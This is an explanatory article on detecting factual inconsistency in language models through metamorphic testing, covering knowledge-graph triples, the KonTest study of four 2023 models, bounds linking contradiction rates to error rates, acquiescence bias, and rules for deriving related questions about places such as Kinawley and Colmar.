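# Detecting Factual Inconsistency Across the Answers of Multiple Language Models

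## What a contradiction between answers shows

A large language model can contradict itself when it answers separate questions. For example, it may answer yes to "Is Kinawley in Ulster?" and no to "Does Ulster contain Kinawley?" Both answers depend on whether Kinawley, a village, is in the Irish province of Ulster, so at least one is wrong, and even a reader who has never heard of Kinawley can tell. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) reports contradictions of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which gave opposite yes-or-no answers to equivalent questions about Kinawley, Ulster and Ireland, both in separate conversations and within a single one.

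### Facts as triples

To look for such conflicts in bulk, researchers first write each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Kinawley, located in, Ulster). The direction of the relation matters, since Ulster is not in Kinawley. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, which can be drawn as points for things and arrows for the relations between them. Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, has relations that link a place to the administrative area that contains it, an album to its performer and a song to its album.

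A single triple can determine the answers to several questions, and two triples that share an entity determine more. For example, if Kinawley is in Ulster and Ulster is in Ireland, then Kinawley is in Ireland. A question set is a group of questions whose answers are logically connected in this way. A consistency check is a rule that specifies which combinations of answers within the set cannot all be true, and a contradiction is any such combination.

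### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output passes or fails. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling the correct output for a given input from a potentially incorrect one. For factual questions, the obvious oracle is a list of accepted answers, or answer key. Someone can compile one for a few hundred questions about well-known places, but the cost rises quickly as the number of questions grows. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models are so sensitive to phrasing that real confidence often requires millions of test inputs, far more than a team can usually pay people to label.

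Chen, Cheung and Yiu had already proposed a way around the problem in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points of a network whose links run both ways. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But the distance from y to x must equal the distance from x to y, so the tester can swap the ends, run the program again and compare the two distances. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in the step that updates distances, and the program returned a plausible distance of 34 from c to a. Running it from a to c, and over parts of the route, exposed the fault.

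A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test, the x's are inputs, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For Kinawley, Rᵢ is that x₂ is x₁ reversed from "is in" to "contains", and Rₒ is that f(x₁) = f(x₂). The formula does not include the right answer. Somebody has to write the relation once, and it then applies to every pair of places in the graph.

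### Accuracy, inconsistency, disagreement and chance

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth, which consists of the answer accepted as correct and the source that establishes it. Within-model inconsistency occurs when one model gives contradictory answers to related questions. Between-model disagreement occurs when different models give incompatible answers to the same question. Random variation occurs when one model gives different answers to the same question, repeated word for word.

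A model's answers can vary randomly because, at each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software usually draws one by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely word. Even then, replies to the same question can differ because of details of hardware and implementation, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*.

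Chance alone can produce many contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes to each of two equivalent questions 80% of the time, whatever the wording. If its answers are independent, they will conflict in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. Each conflicting pair still contains a wrong answer, but the tester cannot conclude that the change of wording caused the error.

The term "self-consistency" has several meanings. Some researchers use it for agreement between repeated replies to one question. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures "conceptual self-consistency", meaning whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it generates an answer and when it evaluates one. Spotting a contradiction in a text is a different ability. In one experiment from *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects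 lay on a fictional map. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of cases and its reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. Those models were given the conflicting statements together, whereas a model that answers two questions in separate conversations does not have its other answer to compare.

### From contradiction to error

If a tester gets a yes to "Is Kinawley in Ulster?" and a no to "Does Ulster contain Kinawley?", one of the answers must be false, because the first affirms that Kinawley is in Ulster and the second denies it. The tester has found an error without looking up where Kinawley is.

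A contradiction does not show which answer is false. Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to judge whether a statement followed from a short description of a man. The model answered "neutral" to the original wording, meaning that the description neither supported nor ruled out the statement. It answered that the statement did follow when given a paraphrase. The contradiction showed that there was an error, but the researchers had to consider the content to see that "neutral" was right, because the man might have been playing at home rather than performing.

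Two yes-or-no questions about a true triple have four possible outcomes. The table sorts them by whether the answers agree and whether the first answer is right.

| | "Is Kinawley in Ulster?" | "Does Ulster contain Kinawley?" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | yes | yes |
| Consistent and wrong | no | no |
| Inconsistent, opening answer right | yes | no |
| Inconsistent, opening answer wrong | no | yes |

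When two answers to the same yes-or-no question contradict each other, one must be wrong, but without an answer key we can't tell which. Nor can we tell whether two matching answers are both right or both wrong. Open questions are worse because contradictory answers can both be wrong, as when a model incorrectly places Kinawley in Munster on one occasion and in Connacht on another.

Agreement between answers therefore doesn't prove that they are correct. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction for program checkers, which are small programs that verify the output of other programs. An output that the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but one that it accepts may still be wrong. This is a practical worry for language models because they can make self-consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats however often it gets the question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these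 errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each wrong answer that a model gave at temperature zero, drew 15 more replies at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine sizes of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one reply to the next, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so.

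Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that samples several replies and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, as expected, since those errors by definition show no spread. The trend with size seems more important. If it carries over to related questions, a falling rate of contradiction in larger models would partly mean that the remaining errors have become harder to detect. It may not carry over, because the experiment repeated one wording, and reversing the question might change some answers that repetition does not.

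### How many errors a contradiction rate implies

The contradiction rate also sets a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose a tester asks a model n pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions, with no question in more than one pair, and the model contradicts itself on a share c of the pairs. Each of those cn pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, and the other pairs may contain wrong answers too. At least cn of the 2n answers are therefore wrong, which is a share of c/2. For example, a contradiction rate of 24% means that at least 12% of the answers are wrong.

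The pairs that agree may add to this. Let b be the share of all pairs in which both answers are wrong. The error rate is then

e = c/2 + b

and b can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − c. At c = 24%, logic alone allows an error rate of anything between 12% and 88%. The ceiling is there only because each contradictory pair also contains a right answer, and it is far too high to reassure anybody. At c = 0 the model may be perfect or wrong about everything.

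Ranking models by contradiction rate can therefore reverse their ranking by accuracy. A model with c = 24% and b = 0 gets 12% of its answers wrong, while a model with c = 4% and b = 30% gets 32% wrong despite having one-sixth the contradiction rate.

The divisor depends on how many answers the check compares. In a check of three answers, such as the chain from Kinawley through Ulster to Ireland, a contradiction means at least one of the three is wrong, so the bound drops to c/3. If the same answer appears in several checks, one mistake can cause several contradictions, and adding them up overstates the minimum number of errors. The count is more direct when several models answer one yes-or-no question. If seven answer yes and three answer no, either the three or the seven are wrong.

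### When an apparent contradiction is not one

This reasoning assumes that the two questions have the same meaning, refer to the same subject at the same point in time, and have a definite answer, and a tester can be wrong about any of these.

Kinawley is a good test of the premise about reference. Rajan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 accepted that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, but not that Kinawley is in Ireland. These answers seem contradictory, but they could all be true because "Ireland" names both an island and a state. The village of Kinawley is in Northern Ireland, which is on the island but outside the state. All three answers are true if "Ireland" means the island in the question about Ulster and the state in the question about Kinawley. The answers alone don't show whether GPT-3.5 read the word in two ways, but its "no" is not clearly a mistake.

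Correct answers can also seem to conflict when they refer to different times. "Yes" is correct for both "Was Colmar in France?" and "Was Colmar in Germany?", because Germany held the city from 1871 to 1918. The two answers might look incompatible because no city lies in two countries at once. Other questions have no definite answer. The civil parish of Kinawley, as opposed to the village, straddles the border, so a model could defend either "yes" or "no" when asked whether the parish is in Northern Ireland.

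The premises sometimes fail in practice. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be real faults. Terragni lists some causes of false violations, including a deliberate misspelling that turns a word into another word, a paraphrase that shifts the meaning, and two different outputs that are both acceptable. If the same proportion held for a contradiction rate of 24%, only 14.4% of pairs would truly contradict, and the guaranteed error rate would fall from 12% to 7.2%. The proportion of real faults is probably higher for questions about a simple relation such as "located in", since the 937 violations came from a wide range of language tasks and many kinds of rewording.

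### From program testing to language models

Researchers applied the idea to programs for about twenty years before they applied it to language. Cho and colleagues searched for papers that apply metamorphic relations to natural-language systems and found 44 that met their criteria, none from before 2018.

Two 2019 papers on question answering used much the same idea. In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, Ray, Sikka and colleagues observed that a model which describes a balloon in a picture as red might answer no to "Is the balloon red?" In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh generated such follow-up questions automatically, for pictures and for written passages. One model answered that there was one bird in a photograph, then answered no when asked if there was one bird, yes when asked if there were two, and no when asked if there were any. Ribeiro and colleagues also put the follow-up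 questions to people, who saw the original question and answer but not the picture or passage. People could answer at least 95% of the time, and 97% of those answers matched the expected one, which is good evidence that the expected answers followed from the original ones.

Three models that answer questions about images were tested on whether, after answering with a number n, they would reject n + 1. They did so in only 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the worst of them had a component built specifically for counting. Accuracy and consistency did not move together across the models. Retraining on generated follow-up questions raised the models' consistency on other generated follow-ups from 72–75% to about 95%, but raised it by only three to six points on follow-ups written by people, because the models had mostly learned the question patterns.

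The same failures turned up in language models that answer from what they learned in training, without a picture or passage to consult. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Macaw, a question-answering model, accepted that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but not that a magpie has wings. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Research increased after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and grew faster after 2024; Zheng and colleagues count 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Rajan and colleagues (2024) contributed a way to generate thousands of tests from a handful of sentence templates by drawing the questions from a knowledge graph.

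## A complete test of four models, from knowledge graph to error rates

Rajan and colleagues ran their tool, KonTest (short for knowledge-based consistency testing), on four models released in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro were commercial, while Meta's Llama 2 7B and a version of Falcon 7B that Nomic AI had trained further were small models that anyone could download. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so their error rates don't describe current models. The procedure is still in use, though, and the published counts are detailed enough to show where it can mislead.

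### Choosing the facts

A tester starts KonTest with a list of seed entities. Rajan and colleagues used the ten countries with the highest GDP per person for places, and the top 200 acts since 2000 from a chart website for music.

KonTest then queries Wikidata level by level. For each country, it collects the administrative divisions, then their subdivisions, down to a depth that the tester sets. For each act, it collects the albums that list the act as performer, then the songs and singles on each album. An entity with nothing beneath it is a leaf node. Rajan and colleagues randomly selected 50 leaf nodes for places and 50 for music, and kept the chain from each leaf up to its seed, such as Kinawley → Ulster → Ireland.

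The place chains contain 294 pairs of names and the music chains 146. These totals match 50 place chains, 48 with four places and two with three, and 50 music chains, 48 with a song, album and act and two with only two members. Thousands of checks therefore come from just 100 chains. Rich countries and chart acts probably also get more coverage in training text than most places and musicians, which would make the questions easier than those from a random sample. The facts were at least not too new for the models, since over 90% of the entities were in Wikidata before 2020.

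### Writing and asking the questions

The algorithm that generates the questions processes one chain at a time. It pairs each entity with every other entity in the chain, looks up the relation between them and inserts both names into a sentence template for that relation. It then uses a second template to express the same fact in other words, which gives questions such as "Is Kinawley in Ulster?" and "Does Ulster contain Kinawley?" Because the pairs aren't limited to neighbours, it also generates questions that link Kinawley directly to Ireland. Two templates were enough for all 6,730 checks on places.

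Before each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to be concise and to answer yes or no, and they set the temperature to zero where they could. They asked each question in its own conversation, which they call an atomic query. They then asked both questions in one conversation, and repeated this in the opposite order. Each pair of names produces six answers. KonTest discards any reply that doesn't begin with yes or no, and 96.4% of the checks passed this filter.

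### The two oracles

KonTest's metamorphic oracle requires equivalent questions to get the same answer. It makes five comparisons for each pair of names:

- one between the two answers from separate conversations;
- two between answers within the same conversation, one for each order of asking;
- two between a question asked alone and the same question asked second, after its equivalent.

The ontological oracle looks for cases where the model affirms each step in a chain of facts but not the conclusion. KonTest first builds a graph of the model's answers, drawing an arrow from one entity to another whenever the model answers yes. An algorithm called the graph checker then goes through every pair of entities. If a direct arrow joins the pair, the checker counts that fact as covered. If the pair is connected only by an indirect route through other entities, the checker records an error.

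Reversing the question can't expose every error of this kind. A model might deny that Kinawley is in Ireland and also deny that Ireland contains Kinawley. Those two answers agree, so the metamorphic oracle passes them, although they conflict with what the model said about Ulster. The chain rule is safe for places as long as the names keep the same meaning. It is a little riskier for music, because a guest may perform a song on another artist's album.

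### How often the models contradicted themselves

KonTest found 1,917 errors in 9,979 valid checks, or 19.2%. The metamorphic oracle detected 1,784 of them in 8,482 checks (21.0%), and the ontological oracle detected 133 in 1,497 checks (8.9%).

Simple probability explains much of why the ontological rate is lower, though Rajan and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of that oracle. A model that answered by tossing a coin would fail half of all metamorphic checks but only one in eight checks on a chain of three, because one of the eight possible combinations of answers (yes, yes, no) breaks the rule. In music, where no chain is longer than three, the models failed 22.4% of metamorphic checks and 6.3% of ontological ones. Both are about half the coin-toss rate, so the models don't seem to have been any better at chains than at rewordings.

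A model also passes the chain check automatically if it denies one of the steps. This probably makes GPT-3.5 look more consistent than it is, since it had the lowest ontological rate on places and also answered "no" most often.

The table gives the share of valid checks on places that each model failed.

| Model | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Asked alone against asked second | Ontological | All checks |
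|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17.3% | 1.0% | 17.7% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 19.7% | 4.5% | 28.3% | 9.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 9.6% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 5.8% | 23.7% |

The overall rates for music were similar: 15.9% for Gemini, 16.6% for Falcon, 22.5% for GPT-3.5 and 27.3% for Llama 2.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are almost tied on places, but how the questions were asked affected them differently. Llama 2 contradicted itself most when the questions came in separate conversations, and much less when they came together. GPT-3.5 was close to Gemini and Falcon in separate conversations, but contradicted itself on more than a third of checks within a single conversation, even though its previous answer was in the text. Which model looks worst therefore depends on which arrangement a tester uses.

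Gemini's error rate within a conversation is only 1.0%, probably because it tends to repeat its previous answer. If it always did so, each of its 51 clashes between separate conversations would reappear twice when KonTest compared questions asked alone with the same questions asked second, giving 102 errors. The actual count is 104. For music, the same reasoning predicts 78 errors, and the actual count is 77. Gemini's low rate within a conversation is therefore weak evidence about its knowledge. Its overall rate mostly counts the same clashes three times, while averaging in hundreds of checks that it passed by repetition.

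Wording mattered a great deal for some models. Llama 2 failed to affirm 12.9% of the place facts under one template and 47.3% under the other. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A", could explain the gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. When models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of answers in the direct form and 74% in the reverse. When models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were easier for nine of them and about equally hard for the other four. KonTest supplies both names and asks for a yes or no, which is closer to picking than to producing. If the same pattern held for Llama 2, the template's wording is a more likely cause than a failure to learn the reversed fact.

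### The knowledge gap

Every question in KonTest comes from a link in Wikidata, so the expected answer is always yes. KonTest can therefore also measure the knowledge gap, the share of facts that a model fails to affirm. It counts a fact as missing only if the model answers yes to neither template. Across the four models, this happened in 290 of 1,760 cases, or 16.5%.

This rule is lenient because one yes out of two is enough. A model that answered by coin toss would have a gap of 25%, and two results were worse: GPT-3.5 on places (29.6%) and Llama 2 on music (38.4%). If a yes were required under both templates, the overall gap would rise to 749 of 1,760, or 42.6%. Either rule is acceptable, but readers need to know which one produced the figure. Rajan and colleagues also tried combining the four models in a vote weighted by their contradiction counts, which reduced the gap by about a third.

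The gap supplies b in the formula e = c/2 + b, which the contradiction rate c does not measure. The term b is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, which here means that both are no. On places, Gemini and GPT-3.5 contradicted themselves at similar rates in separate conversations: c is 17.3% for Gemini and 21.1% for GPT-3.5, if we count one unusable reply from GPT-3.5 as a contradiction. Contradictions alone therefore imply error rates of at least 8.7% and 10.5%. But both answers were wrong on 13.6% of Gemini's pairs and 29.6% of GPT-3.5's, so their full error rates are 22.3% and 40.1%, assuming that Wikidata is right.

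GPT-3.5 was wrong nearly twice as often as the other model, but it repeated most of its errors in both wordings. Judged only by their contradictions, the two models would have seemed about equally reliable.

### Replacing the parts with GPT-3.5

Rajan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do KonTest's work. Using the place questions, they gave GPT-3.5 each of the three jobs in turn: supplying the facts, writing the questions and spotting the contradictions.

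GPT-3.5 was a poor source of facts. When asked where each of the 50 leaf nodes was, it gave 30 right answers (60%), 15 wrong ones and five in an unusable format. It reconstructed 200 of the 294 links between places (68%). Most of the other 94 were missing or unusable, and only 25 were wrong. Wrong links are worse than missing ones because they can make a correct model look mistaken, while missing links only make the test smaller.

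*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger experiment with a newer model. It examines GPTKB, a knowledge base extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPTKB's accuracy was lower than common benchmarks would suggest, and most of the false triples attached a wrong object to a real subject. Some relations had also lost their direction because the process that grouped similar relations had merged "founder" with "founder of". More than 4,000 triples about family ties linked a fictional character to a real person, or the reverse. A question set built on such triples would inherit these faults.

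GPT-3.5 did better at writing questions. Given three examples and the correct relations from Wikidata, it wrote tests that exposed errors in 17.5% of valid checks on the other three models, compared with 16.8% for the templates. I wouldn't read much into the difference, since a badly worded question can also produce contradictions. Some of its questions had to be rejected, such as whether the County of Capellen was in the County of Capellen.

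When used to spot contradictions, GPT-3.5 found 721 of the 742 metamorphic errors that KonTest had found, but it also raised 550 false alarms, which made up 40.1% of everything it flagged. Another 101 of its reports involved replies that KonTest's yes-or-no rule could not check. Of the false alarms, 453 concerned Falcon's answers and only four concerned Gemini's.

For the chains, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 all the questions and answers along each path and checked its verdicts by hand. KonTest had found errors in 75 of 300 paths. GPT-3.5 flagged 201 paths, and 128 of those (63.7%) were false alarms. Flagging every path would have produced 75% false alarms, so GPT-3.5's judgement added little. A few lines of ordinary code can compare yes and no answers without false alarms, so there is little reason to use a model for this.

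### When the right answer is always yes

KonTest cannot detect a program that answers "yes" to every question, because that program would get a perfect score, with no contradictions and no knowledge gap. A program that always answered "no" would also have no contradictions, but its knowledge gap would be 100%, so KonTest would detect it.

Survey researchers call this habit in people acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a definition from that field: "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content".

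This problem affects KonTest's results. Falcon, one of the two smallest models, had the smallest gap on places at 3.1%, which Rajan and colleagues attribute to its tendency to answer yes whatever the question. They conclude that a larger model doesn't necessarily have more knowledge or give more consistent answers. Falcon is poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. We also can't check their explanation of Falcon's score from these data, because every fact in them is true, so a model with the relevant knowledge would give the same answers as one that always agrees.

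The researchers left out false relations because Wikidata is incomplete. A missing link doesn't prove that a relation is false, and a tester who assumed so could mark a correct yes as an error. This is a real obstacle for music, since an album may have a second performer whom nobody has entered. It is easy to avoid for places, because if Kinawley is in Ulster, then Ulster can't be in Kinawley, whatever links are missing from the graph. Asking one extra question about each pair, with the two places swapped, would have exposed a model that answers yes to everything.

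*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses similar questions in pairs, such as "Is Deir Huwayt located south of Qabu Shamsiyah?" and the same question with the names swapped. The correct answer to one of the two must be no. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the first correctly in eight of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, so it usually gave the same answer to both.

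*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) builds the safeguard into its scoring. It pairs each question q with an opposite question q̄, for example by changing "east of" to "west of", and calculates

Consistency = (1/|Q|) Σ Acc(q) · Acc(q̄)

where |Q| is the number of pairs, and Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A pair scores only if both answers are right. A model that always says yes gets half the questions right and scores zero. The price is that this "consistency" needs an answer key, and it can't separate a model that contradicts itself from one that is consistently wrong.

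Swapping the names also makes it possible to check a model's answers for loops, such as A before B, B before C, and C before A. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* also turns the answers into a graph, and bases its score on how many of them would have to change to remove the loops. KonTest's graph can't contain a loop of this kind because KonTest's questions don't include the swapped version, such as whether Ireland is in Kinawley.

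*Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) went further by including questions about links absent from its graph. It tested nine open models on 119 clusters of related questions, 96 of them about single links, including negative and inverse ones. Adding the missing facts to the prompt reduced but did not eliminate the contradictions.

### Later tests on newer models

Rajan and colleagues repeated their runs about eight months later and found somewhat lower error rates for the commercial models. Newer studies apply similar rules to other material, so their error rates can't be compared with KonTest's to show a trend.

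This kind of testing can be extended to more complicated questions. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, argue that earlier work concentrated on simple paraphrases and neglected queries that require more logical reasoning. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) generates its tests from knowledge graphs, as KonTest does, with roughly 500 to 1,000 examples for each of five rules. One rule is the chain rule, and another requires a model to accept exactly one of a statement and its negation, which a model that accepts everything would always break.

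Recent models still contradict themselves, even when they answer the original question almost perfectly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several of them on 350 families of logically reworded questions at temperature zero. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent across only 60.3% of the families. With reasoning set to high, its consistency rose to 85.4% and its accuracy fell to 96.0%. The older o4-mini was the most consistent, at 96.9%. These questions test logic rather than knowledge of places, but they show that high accuracy on one wording doesn't guarantee consistent answers across others.

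Error rates can also depend on the relation being tested. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both of KonTest's ideas to the order of events in stories. If a model puts event A before event B, it must also put B after A, and its answers about two pairs of events can determine what it must answer about a third. The Gemini model in that study broke the first rule in 14.7% of cases where one event simply came before the other, and in 51.1% of cases where the two events ended together but one started later. DeepSeek's model almost never broke this rule for any relation, but it often got the relation itself wrong.

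## Generating related questions from one relation

KonTest derives its tests only by rewording a fact or following a chain of linked entities. Most relations support other kinds of derived questions too, but the valid ones depend on the logic of the relation. If France borders Germany, then Germany borders France, but if Colmar is in France, then France is not in Colmar. A tester who applies the wrong rule will count correct answers as contradictions.

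Zheng and colleagues call the starting question the source input and a question derived from it a follow-up input. Some follow-ups depend on the model's reply. For example, if a model answers "Haut-Rhin" when asked which French department Colmar is in, the tester can ask whether Haut-Rhin contains Colmar. Starting with a yes-or-no question is simpler because the tester can write all the questions in advance.

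In the rules below, r(a, b) means that a has the relation r to b. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ↔ means that two statements are either both true or both false.

### Rewording and negating a question

A paraphrase p′ has the same meaning as the original question p, so the two must get the same answer:

p ↔ p′

"Is Colmar in France?" and "Is Colmar located in France?" are a safe pair because they mean the same thing. The relation "was performed by" is less safe, because a song "by" someone can be one they performed or one they wrote. Jeff Buckley performed "Hallelujah" but Leonard Cohen wrote it, so a model could reasonably answer yes to "Did Jeff Buckley perform 'Hallelujah'?" and no to "Is 'Hallelujah' by Jeff Buckley?"

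A question and its negation must get opposite answers. Cheng and colleagues write this rule as p ⊕ ¬p, where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two statements is true. A model that answers yes to "Is Colmar in France?" must answer no to "Is it false that Colmar is in France?" The question "Is Colmar not in France?" is a poor test, since "no" could mean either that Colmar isn't in France or that the suggestion is wrong.

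Cho and colleagues compiled 191 metamorphic relations, including one that replaces a comparative word with its antonym and expects a different answer. This rule fails for "is taller than" because an opposite is not always a negation. If two people are the same height, neither is taller or shorter than the other, so the answer is no both times.

### Swapping the two names

"Is in" and "contains" are inverse relations: they express the same fact from opposite ends. *Knowledge Graph Completion by Intermediate Variables Regularization* (2025), a paper on predicting missing links, defines r₁ as inverse to r₂ if, for all h and t,

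r₁(h, t) → r₂(t, h)

This definition gives an implication in only one direction. If Alex is Sam's father, then Sam is Alex's child, but Sam would also be Alex's child if Alex were the mother. Answering yes to "Is Alex Sam's father?" and no to "Is Sam Alex's child?" is therefore a contradiction, but answering no to the first and yes to the second may be correct. The tester can require the same answer to both questions only when each statement implies the other, as with "X is in Y" and "Y contains X".

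A knowledge graph can supply inverse pairs in bulk. To build its benchmark, *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) took pairs of entities from two existing datasets, queried Wikidata for every relation between them, kept the relations on a predefined list of inverses, and labelled each direction separately. This gave 5,457 example sentences, but coverage was uneven. The relation "child" accounted for 988 sentences, and four of the 16 inverse pairs in one of the datasets had none.

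A relation is symmetric if it is its own inverse:

r(a, b) → r(b, a)

"Shares a border with" is symmetric, so "Does France border Germany?" and "Does Germany border France?" need the same answer. "Is in" is asymmetric, meaning r(a, b) → ¬r(b, a), so a model can't consistently answer yes to both "Is Colmar in France?" and "Is France in Colmar?" Some relations, such as "is the brother of", are neither. If Alex is Sam's brother, Sam may be Alex's brother or sister, so the tester can't derive an answer by swapping the names.

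### Chains and combinations of facts

A relation is transitive if it carries over from one link to the next:

r(a, b) ∧ r(b, c) → r(a, c)

The relation "is a" is transitive. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the example that a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. KonTest's chain checks use transitivity. "Shares a border with" is not transitive, since France borders Germany and Germany borders Poland, but France doesn't border Poland.

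Cheng and colleagues note that the work of testing every possible chain grows with the cube of the number of items, and 100 places already give 970,200 ordered groups of three. Testing only the chains in a knowledge graph avoids most of this work, because nearly all of those groups have no links between their items.

Inheritance passes a property from a class to its members:

member(x, C) ∧ has(C, p) → has(x, p)

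If medical specialists must have board certification and a surgeon is a medical specialist, then a surgeon must have it too. This inference is valid only if the property holds for every member of the category. "Birds can fly" is a reasonable generalisation, but it has exceptions, so a model can accept it, accept that a penguin is a bird and deny that penguins can fly without making a mistake that is useful to a tester.

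Composition combines different relations to reach a new one:

r₁(a, b) ∧ r₂(b, c) → r₃(a, c)

KonTest's music chains are an example. They lead from a song through its album to the performer, and guest performers are the exception. Family relations have similar exceptions. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) uses a dataset of invented families with eight relations. One rule in the dataset is that a son's sister is a daughter. This is always true there, but a real son may have a half-sister by his other parent.

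Even published rules need checking against an example. Under one rule in the catalogue by Cho and colleagues, if x₁ has an asymmetric relation to x₂ and a symmetric relation to x₃, then x₃ should also have the asymmetric relation to x₂. This works if x₁ is a child of x₂ and a full sibling of x₃, because full siblings have the same parents. But the rule would also wrongly imply that Switzerland is in the European Union, because France is a member and borders Switzerland.

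### Relations with only one value

Some relations allow only one object for each subject. The rule is

r(a, b) ∧ r(a, c) → b = c

A person has only one town of birth, so a model can't be right that the same person was born in both Warsaw and Kraków. It can correctly answer no to both, because the person may have been born elsewhere. Citizenship isn't limited to one country, so a model can correctly answer yes for two.

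For "is in", the rule depends on the level of the places. Colmar is in both Haut-Rhin and France without conflict because France contains Haut-Rhin. It can't be in two departments or, at least today, in two countries.

### Recording the properties first

Before generating questions, the tester should record which of these rules hold for each relation, the relation's direction, the date the questions refer to, and what kinds of thing can fill each place. The table gives a minimal record for five relations.

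| Relation | Inverse | Answer after swapping the names | Transitive? | One value only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in (administrative area) | contains | no | yes | one at each level |
| shares a border with | itself | the same | no | no |
| is a brother of | has as a brother | can't be derived | only with full siblings | no |
| was born in (town) | is the birthplace of | no | no | yes |
| was performed by | performed | no | no | no |

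The tester can use the graph to find mistakes in the record. If the tester has marked a relation as having one value but many subjects in Wikidata have two, either the record is wrong or those entries need checking. But because Wikidata is incomplete, a missing direct link from Colmar to France wouldn't show that "is in" isn't transitive.

### Seven questions about Colmar

The following question set, invented for illustration, starts from two facts: Colmar is in Haut-Rhin, and Haut-Rhin is in France.

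| | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Is Colmar in France? | yes |
| Q2 | Does France contain Colmar? | yes |
| Q3 | Is Colmar in Haut-Rhin? | yes |
| Q4 | Does Haut-Rhin contain Colmar? | yes |
| Q5 | Is Haut-Rhin in France? | yes |
| Q6 | Does France contain Haut-Rhin? | yes |
| Q7 | Is Colmar in Germany? | no |

Q7 is a negative control, a question whose correct answer is no. A model that answers yes to every question would get six of the seven right, or 86%, so a real test needs more negative controls.

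The record for "is in" yields six checks, none of which uses the column of correct answers. The last column below gives the chance that a model would fail the check if it answered each question by tossing a coin.

| Check | Rule | Derivation | Failure by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 and Q2 get the same answer | inverse | 1/2 |
| 2 | Q3 and Q4 get the same answer | inverse | 1/2 |
| 3 | Q5 and Q6 get the same answer | inverse | 1/2 |
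| 4 | If Q3 and Q5 are yes, Q1 is yes | transitivity, "is in" | 1/8 |
| 5 | If Q4 and Q6 are yes, Q2 is yes | transitivity, "contains" | 1/8 |
| 6 | Q1 and Q7 are not both yes | exclusivity | 1/4 |

Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 possible combinations, and only ten of them pass all six checks. One of the ten is entirely correct. Another is all no's. A third has yes for Q3, Q4 and Q7 and no for the rest, which places both Colmar and Haut-Rhin in Germany. The checks can't detect wrong answers about Colmar's location when those answers are consistent with each other.

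The checks also overlap. A model that gets only Q1 wrong fails checks 1 and 4, while a model that gets only Q3 wrong fails just check 2. If the answers within each inverse pair agree, checks 4 and 5 always give the same result.

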